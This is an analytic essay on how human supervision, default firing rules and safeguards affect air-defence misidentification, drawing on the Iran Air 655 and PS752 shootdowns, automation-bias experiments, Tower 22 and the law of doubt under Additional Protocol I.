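Designers often try to make up for weak recognition software by having a person check its targets. This works if the person knows something the software doesn't, or can wait and find out. In 1988 and 2020, people who were expecting an attack made the final decision to fire missiles that destroyed two airliners and killed 466 passengers and crew.

### Approving, stopping and setting the rules

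A person can supervise an automatic weapon in three ways. Operators must approve each shot in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, but can only stop a shot in its automatic mode. An Aegis crew can set the rules beforehand and leave the rest to the machine.

The table uses the earlier example of a radar that detects an object at 15 km and a gun that opens fire at 2 km. It subtracts six seconds for the system's own reaction.

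| Object | Seconds left for a person | What the person could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light aircraft (50 m/s) | 254 | Look through a camera, radio the pilot and call a control tower |
| Fast jet or subsonic missile (300 m/s) | 37 | Make one short radio call or look at one image |
| Supersonic missile (850 m/s) | 9 | Press a button, but check almost nothing |

If time runs out, a weapon that needs a person's approval won't fire, but one that fires unless someone stops it will. The earlier invented example had 15 unlisted objects, 10 harmless and 5 hostile. Suppose the operator finishes checking 60% of them in time, recognises 90% of the harmless ones checked, and never mistakes an attacker for something harmless.

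| Arrangement | Harmless objects hit | Attackers hit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No human check | 10 | 5 |
| Operator can only stop a shot | 4.6 | 5 |
| Operator must approve, and refuses when unsure | 0.6 | 3 |
| Operator must approve, and approves when unsure | 4.6 | 5 |

The last two rows describe the same equipment. An operator who approves whenever time runs out gets the same results as one who can only stop a shot, so we can predict little about how many harmless objects the weapon will hit from a rule that a human must approve every shot.

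Someone who only sets the rules can't help in those last seconds, but may have had days to think beforehand. They could, for example, forbid firing into a civil air corridor or make the weapon hold fire when its IFF equipment stops working. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, favour this kind of supervision for more autonomous machines. They argue that demanding human control of each action is micromanagement, and that a commander should instead state the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, as officers already do with their subordinates.

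The comparison with subordinates slightly overstates what machines can do. Software with a registry rule keeps applying that rule even when it no longer fits the situation, a mismatch that a good lieutenant can notice in an order. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that machines can meet several principles of this style of command only in some contexts.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Military aircraft used the same airport, and the cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, they fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard.

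Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the Department of Defense released as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988*, however, the operators watching the Aegis screens reported that it was descending and gaining speed.

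The first official account repeated the crew's mistakes. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the plane had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, at more than 500 mph and outside its normal air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty found that it was climbing at 10,000 feet, at 400 to 475 mph and inside the corridor.

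A crew member searched a registry, a list of scheduled airline flights, but missed Flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late. Later accounts attribute this to confusion over the Gulf's time zones. Even someone who read the list correctly and allowed 15 minutes either way would have found no match, because the list showed only planned departure times.

Other checks failed too. An operator picked up a military transponder code and attributed it to the airliner. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the equipment was still querying the area around the airfield after the airliner had left. The ship also radioed warnings, but the airliner's pilots could have heard only those on the civilian distress frequency, and might not have realised that these were meant for them. One officer told the captain that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the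 captain acknowledged this but still fired.

The captain decided to shoot about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. That was enough time to read its altitude twice and see that it was rising. But the ship was in a gun battle, and its large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so somebody had to compare successive readings. Fogarty thought that stress and an "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major part in the mistake.

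The Pentagon planned to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, and the defense secretary told Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the shootdown as a case of people wrongly rejecting a machine's answer, and write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner. This seems overstated, because Aegis measured the height correctly and received the civilian code but left the crew to decide what the aircraft was. A system following a pure registry rule would have had the same measurements and might still have fired, since nobody had matched the track to the timetable.

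### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier, Iran had launched ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. Its forces expected the United States to strike back, but the authorities had left the airspace open to airliners.

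Iran's civil aviation investigators found in their final report, published in March 2021, that the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign it properly with north, leaving an error of 107 degrees. An aircraft due north of the launcher would therefore appear on the screen slightly south of due east or due west. The airliner was climbing away from the airport but seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west.

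The operator tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message never arrived. The unit's procedures prohibited firing without contact with the centre, but the operator fired anyway. Evidently nothing in the launcher enforced the requirement for human approval. A lock that opened only with a code from the centre would have prevented the shot, though it would also have disarmed the launcher whenever the link failed.

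A list of departures might not have saved the airliner either, because the flight had left nearly an hour late and its position on the operator's screen was wrong. Someone at the command centre with a correctly aligned radar could have noticed that there was no object where the operator reported one. The broken link therefore prevented the operator from getting permission to fire and removed the best chance of discovering the mistake.

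Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. If so, the misidentification created the time limit, because a crew that thinks it is looking at a missile will believe it has only seconds and will skip the checks that would show it has minutes.

The misalignment explains much about the shootdown, but the evidence for it comes from the Iranian government, whose forces fired. Canada criticised the Iranian report for leaving critical questions unanswered. In June 2021, a Canadian forensic team reported that it had found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated.

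### How readily people trust the machine

Hawley studied why Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, had asked for the study because he worried that operators were not taking in what their displays showed and had an "absolute trust in automation". In 2004, Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system, and watched crews train on it and operate it.

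The team traced the problem to decisions made long before the war. Operators' training did not cover the test results that showed Patriot misclassifying tracks. Crews practised fixed routines instead of unfamiliar problems, and the army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The army's own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

The study gives a plausible account of how over-trust develops, but it can't show how common over-trust is, because it worked backwards from two accidents. The units that correctly engaged nine Iraqi missiles presumably had much the same training, and in those cases trusting the system would have looked like good judgement.

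An experiment can measure trust more directly, because the researchers know when the advice is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants decided from the wings and tail of a pictured aircraft whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft.

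In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice supposedly came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the survey described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect. The other rounds had no advice, for comparison.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice on a choice between two options matches a person's first answer about half the time, so participants probably switched in nearly half of the rounds where the advice differed from their first answer.

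Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more willing to follow its advice. The predicted rate of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice picture wrong also switched more often after AI advice, more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

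Participants who changed their answers did not necessarily over-trust the advice. On average, participants identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing. They had little reason to trust their own answers, and nobody had told them that the advice was random.

Kahn and her co-authors ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and looked at the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores, they estimate that the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. (The paper also gives unadjusted figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are lower because they seem to be shares of all the rounds, including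 those with correct advice.)

This suggests that training may help, but the cadets differed from the public in other ways. They knew more about AI, volunteered for the study, and took it three years later, after AI tools had become much more common. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the training caused the difference in results.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably misleading. It would make distrust far more common than over-trust. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, about 519 rounds should have had advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. In those rounds, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice.

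Both experiments may understate over-trust in a real control room. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot operator sees the machine's label first. The advice was also wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people make more errors of over-trust when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Operators of a defence system that is right 999 times in 1,000 might therefore scrutinise it very little the one time it is wrong.

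### Two cases from the war with Iran

People apparently also make these mistakes when no automatic system picks the target, as in the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026. CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many people took to mean a missile battery on the ground. A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. An unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal that a single F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026).

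This account is provisional because CENTCOM declined to comment on the pilot's role while it investigated, and neither government appears to have published findings since.

A fighter pilot should have been able to make a much better check than a missile crew looking at a radar screen. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots normally query the other aircraft's transponder and, if there is no friendly reply, go and look at it. The pilot said that even a missing reply from the F-15Es would not have justified firing unless they had also shown hostile intent. It isn't known whether their transponders were on.

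The pilot may even have had the F-15Es in plain sight. Unconfirmed video suggests that the Kuwaiti jet fired heat-seeking missiles from close range, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026). A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and that the pilot might then have "seen what he wanted to see". He found even this explanation barely plausible. Another commentator asked whether the pilot had fired deliberately. TWZ found that hard to believe, but if he did, the shootdown would not be evidence about identification.

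Kuwaiti forces had good reason to expect an attack. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before, and more drones had reportedly entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly before the shots. If the pilot had already decided the aircraft were Iranian, the three launches may have been one mistake repeated rather than three separate ones. The F-15E crews might not have been able to correct it by radio, because a heat-seeking missile can arrive without warning.

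In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters at close range over northern Iraq, even after a visual check, and shot them down, killing 26 people. *Why Modern Militaries Still Struggle with Friendly Fire* (Abraham, 2026) summarises a review by congressional auditors that described a chain of failures in command, communication and coordination as well as identification.

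Much less is known about the American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Two days later, Central Command announced a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft". *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that a full investigation is under way. The pilot was rescued in good condition.

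According to Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, a US official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet, but it is unclear whether they hit it. Iran's armed forces said that another F-16 had fired, while an Iranian news agency gave a conflicting account. Central Command's statement doesn't name the type of aircraft or explain how its crew chose the target, so it isn't yet clear whether a human check failed or what kind of check there was. Central Command did say that Iran had just launched several drones and missiles at ships and American forces in the area.

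### What a person can add

A person is most useful as a check when they have information the machine hasn't used. In an invented example, software labels 2% of friendly aircraft as threats. An operator with a good camera catches nine in ten of these mistakes, which cuts the rate to 0.2%. If the operator sees only the software's label and track, and so catches just one in ten, the rate is still 1.8%. A second operator at the same screen would probably catch few of the remaining mistakes.

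People can also phone a control tower, remember that a patrol is due back, or notice that the unregistered object is flying like an airliner they saw the day before. Designers could build some of these checks into software, but only for situations they foresaw.

A person can also wait before firing, which might have saved the RAF Tornado in 2003. But waiting lets a real attacker get closer. At the speed Fogarty gave for Flight 655, an aircraft flying straight at a ship comes about 2 km closer every ten seconds. Some delay would have been safe with an airliner, but the captain of the Vincennes feared that an F-14 was about to attack.

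Expecting an attack is reasonable in a war, but it can change how people read the evidence. Suppose a crew thinks an unknown aircraft is equally likely to be an airliner or an attacker, and that a climbing aircraft is ten times as likely to be an airliner. If they correctly see that it is climbing, their estimate of the chance that it is an attacker falls to 9%. If they misread the climb as a dive, and think a diving aircraft is ten times as likely to be an attacker, their estimate rises to 91%. Their expectation of an attack has then affected the estimate twice, through the starting odds and through the misreading.

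Someone who is not under attack may read the same evidence better. The frigate USS Sides was also tracking Flight 655, but it was some distance away and was not fighting gunboats. Its captain considered the aircraft's course, the lack of fighter radar signals and the pattern of earlier flights, and judged that the aircraft was not a threat. If the captain of the Vincennes had called the Sides before firing, he would have had a second opinion from someone who had not heard his operators report a dive.

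## What does fail-safe mean when both firing and holding fire can kill?

A human check can fail or run out of time, so designers still have to decide what a weapon does when nobody knows what an object is. Engineers normally choose whichever option does no harm, but here firing can kill a friendly crew and holding fire can kill the people the weapon protects. Some of the most useful safeguards therefore give the weapon's operators another option, such as sounding an alarm.

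### A rule borrowed from computer security

When a computer can't find someone's name on the list of permitted users, it normally refuses access. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call this principle *fail-safe defaults* and credit it to E. Glaser, who suggested it ten years earlier. They argue that the designers of a large system will always overlook something, so it is safer if whatever they overlooked stays locked.

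They also compare the effects of software mistakes. If a system admits only people with permission, a mistake tends to lock out someone who should get in, and people notice quickly. If it admits everyone except those on a blacklist, a mistake tends to let in an intruder, perhaps without anybody noticing.

Refusing access to a file is safe mainly because people can undo it. The user complains, an administrator corrects the list, and the user gets the file an hour late. The registry rule controls access to airspace in the same way, but refusing access means shooting the aircraft down. People would notice a mistaken shootdown quickly too, but they could not undo it.

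Applying the principle to the weapon instead of the aircraft leads to the opposite rule. The weapon then needs permission to fire, and doesn't get it without proof that the target is hostile. A designer can therefore justify either rule as following fail-safe defaults, depending on which action they think needs permission.

When both firing and holding fire can kill, a useful test is which decision the crew can still reverse. They can reverse a decision to hold fire until the object is too close to stop, which in the earlier example left about four minutes for a light aircraft but nine seconds for a supersonic missile. They can reverse a decision to fire only if they can stop their own missile before it reaches the object. Holding fire is therefore the safer default while an object is far away, but it loses this advantage as the object gets closer.

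### Fire doors and nuclear weapons

An electric lock on a fire door usually opens when the power fails, because trapping people in a burning building is worse than letting in a burglar. The lock on a bank vault should stay shut. Both designers know in advance which failure is worse, but the designer of an air defence system doesn't, because the answer depends on what the object turns out to be.

Nuclear weapons have a similar problem. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma". *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Scott Sagan as writing that military commands "have been asked to do the impossible".

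Engineers have come close to making nuclear weapons fail-safe by using two kinds of part. A *stronglink* is a switch that blocks electrical energy until it receives one particular signal. A *weaklink* is a part that the weapon needs to detonate, and it fails in a fire or crash before the stronglink does. A bad enough accident therefore turns the weapon into a dud. The US requires the chance of a premature nuclear explosion to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million for each accident.

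Engineers developed the stronglinks partly because of a 1961 accident in which a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell out. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) explains that a bomb experiences much the same conditions whether someone drops it deliberately or it falls by accident. Its sensors therefore couldn't establish that anyone meant to use it, so engineers added a signal that unambiguously indicates human intent. An air defence system can't always infer intent from a flight path either, because a damaged friendly jet and an attacker may both fly straight at a base.

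The weaklink, which disables a nuclear weapon in a fire, is much harder to copy in an air defence system. A nuclear weapon doesn't need to work after a fire, so it can safely become useless. An air defence system is most likely to suffer damage, jamming and broken communication links during an attack, just when it is needed. If it shut down in response, the enemy would have an easy way to disable it.

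### When firing by default makes sense

Firing by default makes most sense when many missiles arrive at once, the crew has only seconds, and nobody harmless is in the air. Suppose 30 missiles arrive within a minute and the crew needs ten seconds per missile to confirm that it is hostile. They can confirm only six, so a weapon that requires confirmation would not fire at the other 24.

If one unlisted friendly two-seat jet is also in the area, 30 of the 31 unlisted objects, or about 97%, are hostile. In the earlier example, the threshold for firing at something that might be such a jet was only 6%. US doctrine allows for this kind of situation, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that some systems can detect and engage targets automatically when events move extremely fast and there are many targets.

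Another argument for firing by default is that it gives the enemy much less reason to jam the defence's radios and IFF. If the defence held fire whenever it lacked information, the enemy would gain by jamming them.

But crews can easily be wrong about whether the conditions hold. A mass attack may often coincide with friendly aircraft coming home, as it did on the night the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18. Airliners may also still be flying, as they were near Tehran in 2020.

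The right setting can also change within minutes, as when missiles stop falling and rescue helicopters take off.

### Tower 22

A 2024 attack on an American base shows how holding fire can go wrong. On 28 January, a drone hit the living quarters of Tower 22, a small base in Jordan near the Syrian and Iraqi borders. It killed three soldiers (William Rivers, Kennedy Sanders and Breonna Moffett) and wounded more than 70 people. The United States blamed Iran-backed militias.

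When a drone killed US troops at a base in Jordan, the crew at first seemed to have mistaken it for one of their own. The next day, two unnamed officials said that a US drone had been returning to the base at the same time and that nobody had tried to shoot down the attacking drone (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). A week later, the military's initial assessment was that US forces had probably not detected the drone at all, perhaps because it flew low (Horton, Nakashima and Oakford, *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*).

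The Army's full investigation supports neither account. The Washington Post (2025) obtained a copy, although the Army withheld more than half of its 4,500 pages. Shortly after 4 a.m., the base received a report that a channel linked to local militias had posted about plans for a drone attack. At 5:30 the crew in the operations centre watched a US drone finish a flight. A minute later their radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The crew kept watching the US drone, with their surveillance camera pointed at it, as it came in to land, and the explosion came at 5:35.

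The crew told investigators they had not seen the attack drone on their screens. They described two other objects, which they had taken for birds or thought too far away to matter. It therefore seems that the friendly drone distracted the crew, not that they mistook one drone for the other. The attackers may have timed the attack deliberately.

A rule of firing at anything unlisted would probably not have saved the three soldiers, because the base had nothing that could shoot a drone down. Four months before the attack, the Army's regional headquarters had turned down the base's request for such a system. The base had only electronic equipment for disabling drones or pushing them off course. Using it automatically might have stopped the attacking drone, but might also have interfered with the US drone that was landing.

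The crew could have used the four minutes to send everyone to the bunkers, but nobody gave the order. Investigators found that the crew were exhausted, were unsure of their roles and had an enlisted leader instead of an officer, so they "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". The Army later cut the night shift from 12 hours to 8 and assigned more leaders to the base.

### Safeguards before the shot

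The radar at Tower 22 showed the object as unknown, but nobody acted on it. A separate class for unknown objects keeps the system from labelling an object hostile merely because it isn't on the list, but the class is useful only if it triggers some action, such as pointing a camera at the object. Working through the unknowns takes somebody's attention, and on a busy day most of them will be harmless.

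A designer can also require evidence of hostility before the weapon fires. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mechanisms that need two separate keys, so that no single accident or deception can open them. Modern US nuclear weapons similarly have two stronglinks, one for human intent and another for the weapon's trajectory. An air defence system could require two signs of hostility, such as a dive towards the base and a radar signal of the kind attack aircraft use.

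If a weapon must detect two signs of hostility before firing, and 5% of harmless unlisted objects show each sign independently, only 0.25% show both. But a single power failure can silence both a transponder and a radio, so a missing IFF reply and an unanswered call should count as one sign at most. Requiring two signs also means that an attacker who shows only one gets closer before the weapon fires, or isn't stopped at all.

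Another safeguard is to check that the registry is working. The operators could put a test transponder on a nearby hill and have the system query it every few seconds. If the reply stops appearing on their screens, the fault is probably in their own equipment. This test might have revealed an IFF fault like the one on Gettysburg. It would not detect a dead transponder in an aircraft, and it can miss a fault that comes and goes or affects only some kinds of reply. The operators also have one more device to maintain.

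When the check fails, the system could switch itself from weapons free to weapons tight, so that a missing reply is no longer a reason to fire. This prevents a broken data link from turning every aircraft in range into a target. But an enemy who can jam the IFF can force the switch.

Weapons tight doesn't protect an aircraft that already has the wrong label. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the Patriot battery that shot down the RAF Tornado in 2003 was under weapons tight. The crew could still fire in self-defence because the software had labelled the Tornado a missile. When IFF fails, the system should therefore also stop using the missing reply to classify objects.

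Blocked firing sectors keep a gun or launcher from firing in certain directions, such as towards a control tower or a neighbouring ship. They can prevent accidents in which the weapon points the wrong way, or correctly identifies its target but endangers something else. A blocked sector of 30 degrees leaves a twelfth of the horizon for another weapon to cover, and an enemy who learns where the sector is will try to attack through it.

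Permission to fire at unknown objects can also expire. A commander might allow it for 20 minutes at a time, after which the system returns to weapons tight unless the commander renews the order. The time limit ends an order that would otherwise outlast the attack it was meant for, even if the radio link fails and the commander can't cancel it. Saltzer and Schroeder warn similarly about computers that remember an old permission instead of checking it again. But the permission may run out in the middle of a long attack. Over a 12-hour night, the commander would also have to give the order 36 times and might start doing so without thinking.

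### Warnings and missiles already in the air

A warning is the safeguard most like denying access on a computer, because people can undo it. US doctrine calls for an "all clear" procedure to cancel the warning. The main fault a warning protects against is the crew's uncertainty, since people can take cover before anyone has identified the object.

Sending all 350 people at Tower 22 to the bunkers for 20 minutes would have taken about 117 hours of their combined time. At a hundred false alarms for every real attack, that adds up to about 11,700 hours, or 16 months of one person's life. This is a small loss if it saves even one soldier. The more serious problem is that people may stop going to the bunkers after enough false alarms.

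A warning should need much less evidence than a shot. When a Houthi drone hit a residential building in Yavne, Israel, the military had neither fired at it nor sounded the sirens. i24NEWS reported that, according to the military's inquiry, the air force held fire because it suspected the drone was a civilian aircraft and had not tracked it continuously. The sirens stayed silent because nobody had classified the drone as hostile. Holding fire may have been reasonable given what the operators knew, but sounding the sirens would not have endangered a civilian pilot.

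The last safeguard is to stop a missile after launch. In US doctrine, the order for this is "hold fire", an emergency order under which the crew must stop firing and also stop any missiles already in flight, if that is technically possible. Under the similar-sounding order "cease fire", the crew stops firing at the target, but missiles already in flight may still hit it. An operator who realises the mistake after launch therefore needs to order "hold fire" rather than "cease fire".

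The Washington Times (2025) reports that Gettysburg's second missile deactivated before impact. According to TWZ, the jet's crew saw the motor burn out before the missile missed them and fell into the sea. Neither account makes clear whether someone on the ship sent a command to stop it. TWZ also reports that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard.

Aborting a missile in flight can correct a mistake that every other safeguard has missed, but the crew has only a few seconds to do it. A missile flying at 1,000 m/s reaches a jet 20 km away in 20 seconds or less. The abort command also needs a radio link, which an enemy might jam or imitate. A crew that aborts too readily will sometimes spare an attacker.

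### A friendly jet and an attacker

An invented example shows how these safeguards work together. A friendly two-seat jet with a dead transponder is flying back to base at 200 m/s. The base detects it by radar at 40 km, and its missiles have a range of 20 km, so the jet comes within range 100 seconds after detection.

One design fires at anything unlisted. If a jet sends no IFF reply and matches no flight plan, the system launches a missile as soon as the jet is within range. Under US doctrine, missile defences should be placed so that they can "shoot, look, shoot", which means firing once, checking the result and firing again if necessary. If each shot has a 70% chance of hitting, two shots have a 91% chance of at least one hit.

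The other design has all the safeguards. It labels the jet unknown and sounds the alarm. Its test transponder replies normally, which rules out a fault in the base's own equipment but doesn't clear the jet. The jet's steady descent towards the runway counts in its favour, and flying towards the base is at most one sign of hostility. An operator calls on the radio and the pilot answers. If the radio is dead too, the system still has no second sign of hostility, so it holds fire. The jet lands, and the false alarm has sent everyone on the base to a bunker for a few minutes.

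If an enemy jet flies the same approach with its transponder off, the simple design treats it the same way as the friendly jet and has a 91% chance of shooting it down.

The cautious design holds fire until the attacker, 8 km away, switches on an attack radar and dives at 250 m/s. If the attacker drops its bombs 3 km from the base, the defence has 20 seconds to stop it. The system takes 6 seconds to react and the missile takes about 6 more to arrive, which leaves too little time to check the result and fire again.

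| | Fires at anything unlisted | Has the safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label after no IFF reply | Target | Unknown |
| First action | Fires at 20 km | Sounds the alarm and calls on the radio |
| Chance of shooting down the friendly jet | 91% | Close to zero |
| Chance of shooting down the attacker before it bombs | 91% | 70% |

The attacker raises its chance of getting through from 9% to 30% by staying silent and flying like a friendly aircraft. The alarm offsets part of the added danger because more people are in the bunkers when the bombs fall.

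Whether caution saves more lives than it loses depends on how many silent aircraft are friendly. If each attacker that gets through kills 30 people, caution loses 0.21 × 30, or 6.3 lives, per attacker and saves 0.91 × 2, or about 1.8 lives, per friendly jet. Caution is better if at least four silent friendly jets arrive for every silent attacker. In Iraq in 2003, by the earlier estimate, there were about 46 unlisted friendly flights for every Iraqi missile, so caution would have been much better. In the first days of the 2026 war, attackers far outnumbered unlisted friendly flights, which favours firing.

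A real enemy would also adapt. The Houthi drone that hit an apartment building in Tel Aviv in July 2024 had flown over 2,000 km, crossing Egypt and coming in low from the Mediterranean. The Houthis seem to have cut its explosives from 18 kg to under 10 kg to make room for fuel, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF yet to explain why extended-range drone wasn't engaged*. Radar operators followed it for about six minutes without classifying it as a threat. Janes reported that Israel's air force relied on operators, not automatic classification, to discount harmless aircraft, birds and clouds. In such a system, a drone can get through because nobody flags it.

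Israel responded by doubling the number of radar operators. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF reveals full story of how Houthi drone struck Tel Aviv* suggested this should double the chance of identifying such threats, but the improvement would be smaller. If one operator notices 60% of them, even two working independently would notice only 84%.

### A gun that was not aiming at anything

Some accidents have nothing to do with identifying a target. On 12 October 2007, the South African army lined up eight twin-barrelled anti-aircraft guns, 20 metres apart, at its training centre in Lohatla. The crews were firing at targets on the ground when the gun at the far right jammed. Technicians repaired it, but when its crew started firing again, it swung left along the line of guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

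Defence minister Lekota said in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007) that one barrel had fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second. Press accounts of what he told parliament differ. *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) gives a burst of an eighth of a second, and *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds.

*Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that the army's board of inquiry found a mechanical failure, a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Inspectors then found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended redesigning the guns.

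No identification rule, not even a perfect list of friendly troops, would have prevented these deaths, because the soldiers had not been mistaken for a target. The safeguard that mattered was a blocked firing sector. The gun had computerised limits on where it could point, but they worked only in electric mode, and that day the crews were using manual mode, in which they aim the gun and clamp it in place. Choosing manual control, which many people would consider safer, had removed one of the protections.

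Physical end-stops could have worked in either mode. They would have kept the gun from swinging outside its permitted arc and cut off its electrical and hydraulic systems, but Richard Young, a defence technology expert quoted by Engelbrecht, said they were apparently not in place. The board and the police found no human negligence, but Young was sure there had been some. The dispute is hard to settle from outside. In Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, an opposition politician was still calling for the findings after the government had confirmed that the report was finished. The government replied that, because the matter was sensitive, the chief of the Defence Force would tell the new minister the findings in person if she asked.

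## What do law and policy require when it is unclear what an object is?

In wartime, attackers must generally treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, and must check any target as far as they can. In peacetime, states may not fire at civil aircraft except in self-defence. A rule to fire at anything missing from a registry breaks both the wartime and peacetime requirements, because it makes doubt a sufficient reason to fire. These requirements do not prevent a warship from firing automatically at incoming missiles, and governments disagree about many cases between these two.

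### The presumptions in doubt

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must consider them one. Article 52 covers objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses and schools. If attackers doubt whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, they must presume it is not being used that way. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to call off the attack if they learn the target is civilian.

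Defenders have to follow these rules too. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the treaty defines attacks as violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence".

Article 52 is of limited help with an unlisted object because its presumption of civilian use covers only objects that are normally civilian. Soldiers can apply it to a school when they doubt how the enemy is using the building, but a crew looking at an unexplained radar track can't tell whether the object is normally civilian. Article 49 also limits these rules mainly to fighting that may affect civilians on land, and leaves the older law of air and naval warfare in place. The *San Remo Manual* (1994), an unofficial restatement of the law of naval warfare, has a similar presumption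 for exempt ships and aircraft, such as airliners, but a crew must again know what kind of object it is to apply it.

The duty to verify therefore matters more in air defence, and what is feasible depends on the time available. In the earlier example, a crew had over four minutes before a light aircraft came within gun range, enough to call the pilot and a control tower, but only 15 seconds with a supersonic missile. The law can require several checks in the first case and almost none in the second, whereas a system that relies only on its registry skips them in both.

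None of these presumptions protects friendly military aircraft, because their crews are neither civilians nor the adversary. The losses of the RAF Tornado and the F/A-18s were matters for military discipline and rules of engagement.

### How much doubt is too much?

Read literally, Article 50 of Additional Protocol I would forbid an attack if there were even a 1% chance that the target was a civilian. Few armies could fight under that rule, and governments have read the article more loosely. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. In its 2003 judgment of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether someone with the attacker's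 information could reasonably believe that the target was a combatant.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Its *Law of War Manual* used to deny that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This presumption is broader than Article 52's in one respect, because it covers all objects, including those of unknown type. But the manual doesn't specify how strong the information must be.

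These tests set no percentage threshold, and the ICRC argues that they can't be reduced to numbers. But a commander who knew that only a third of the unlisted objects were hostile, as in the earlier example, could hardly claim to reasonably believe that any particular one was an enemy. That claim would be much easier to defend in the mass attack, where about 97% were hostile.

### People who are out of the fight

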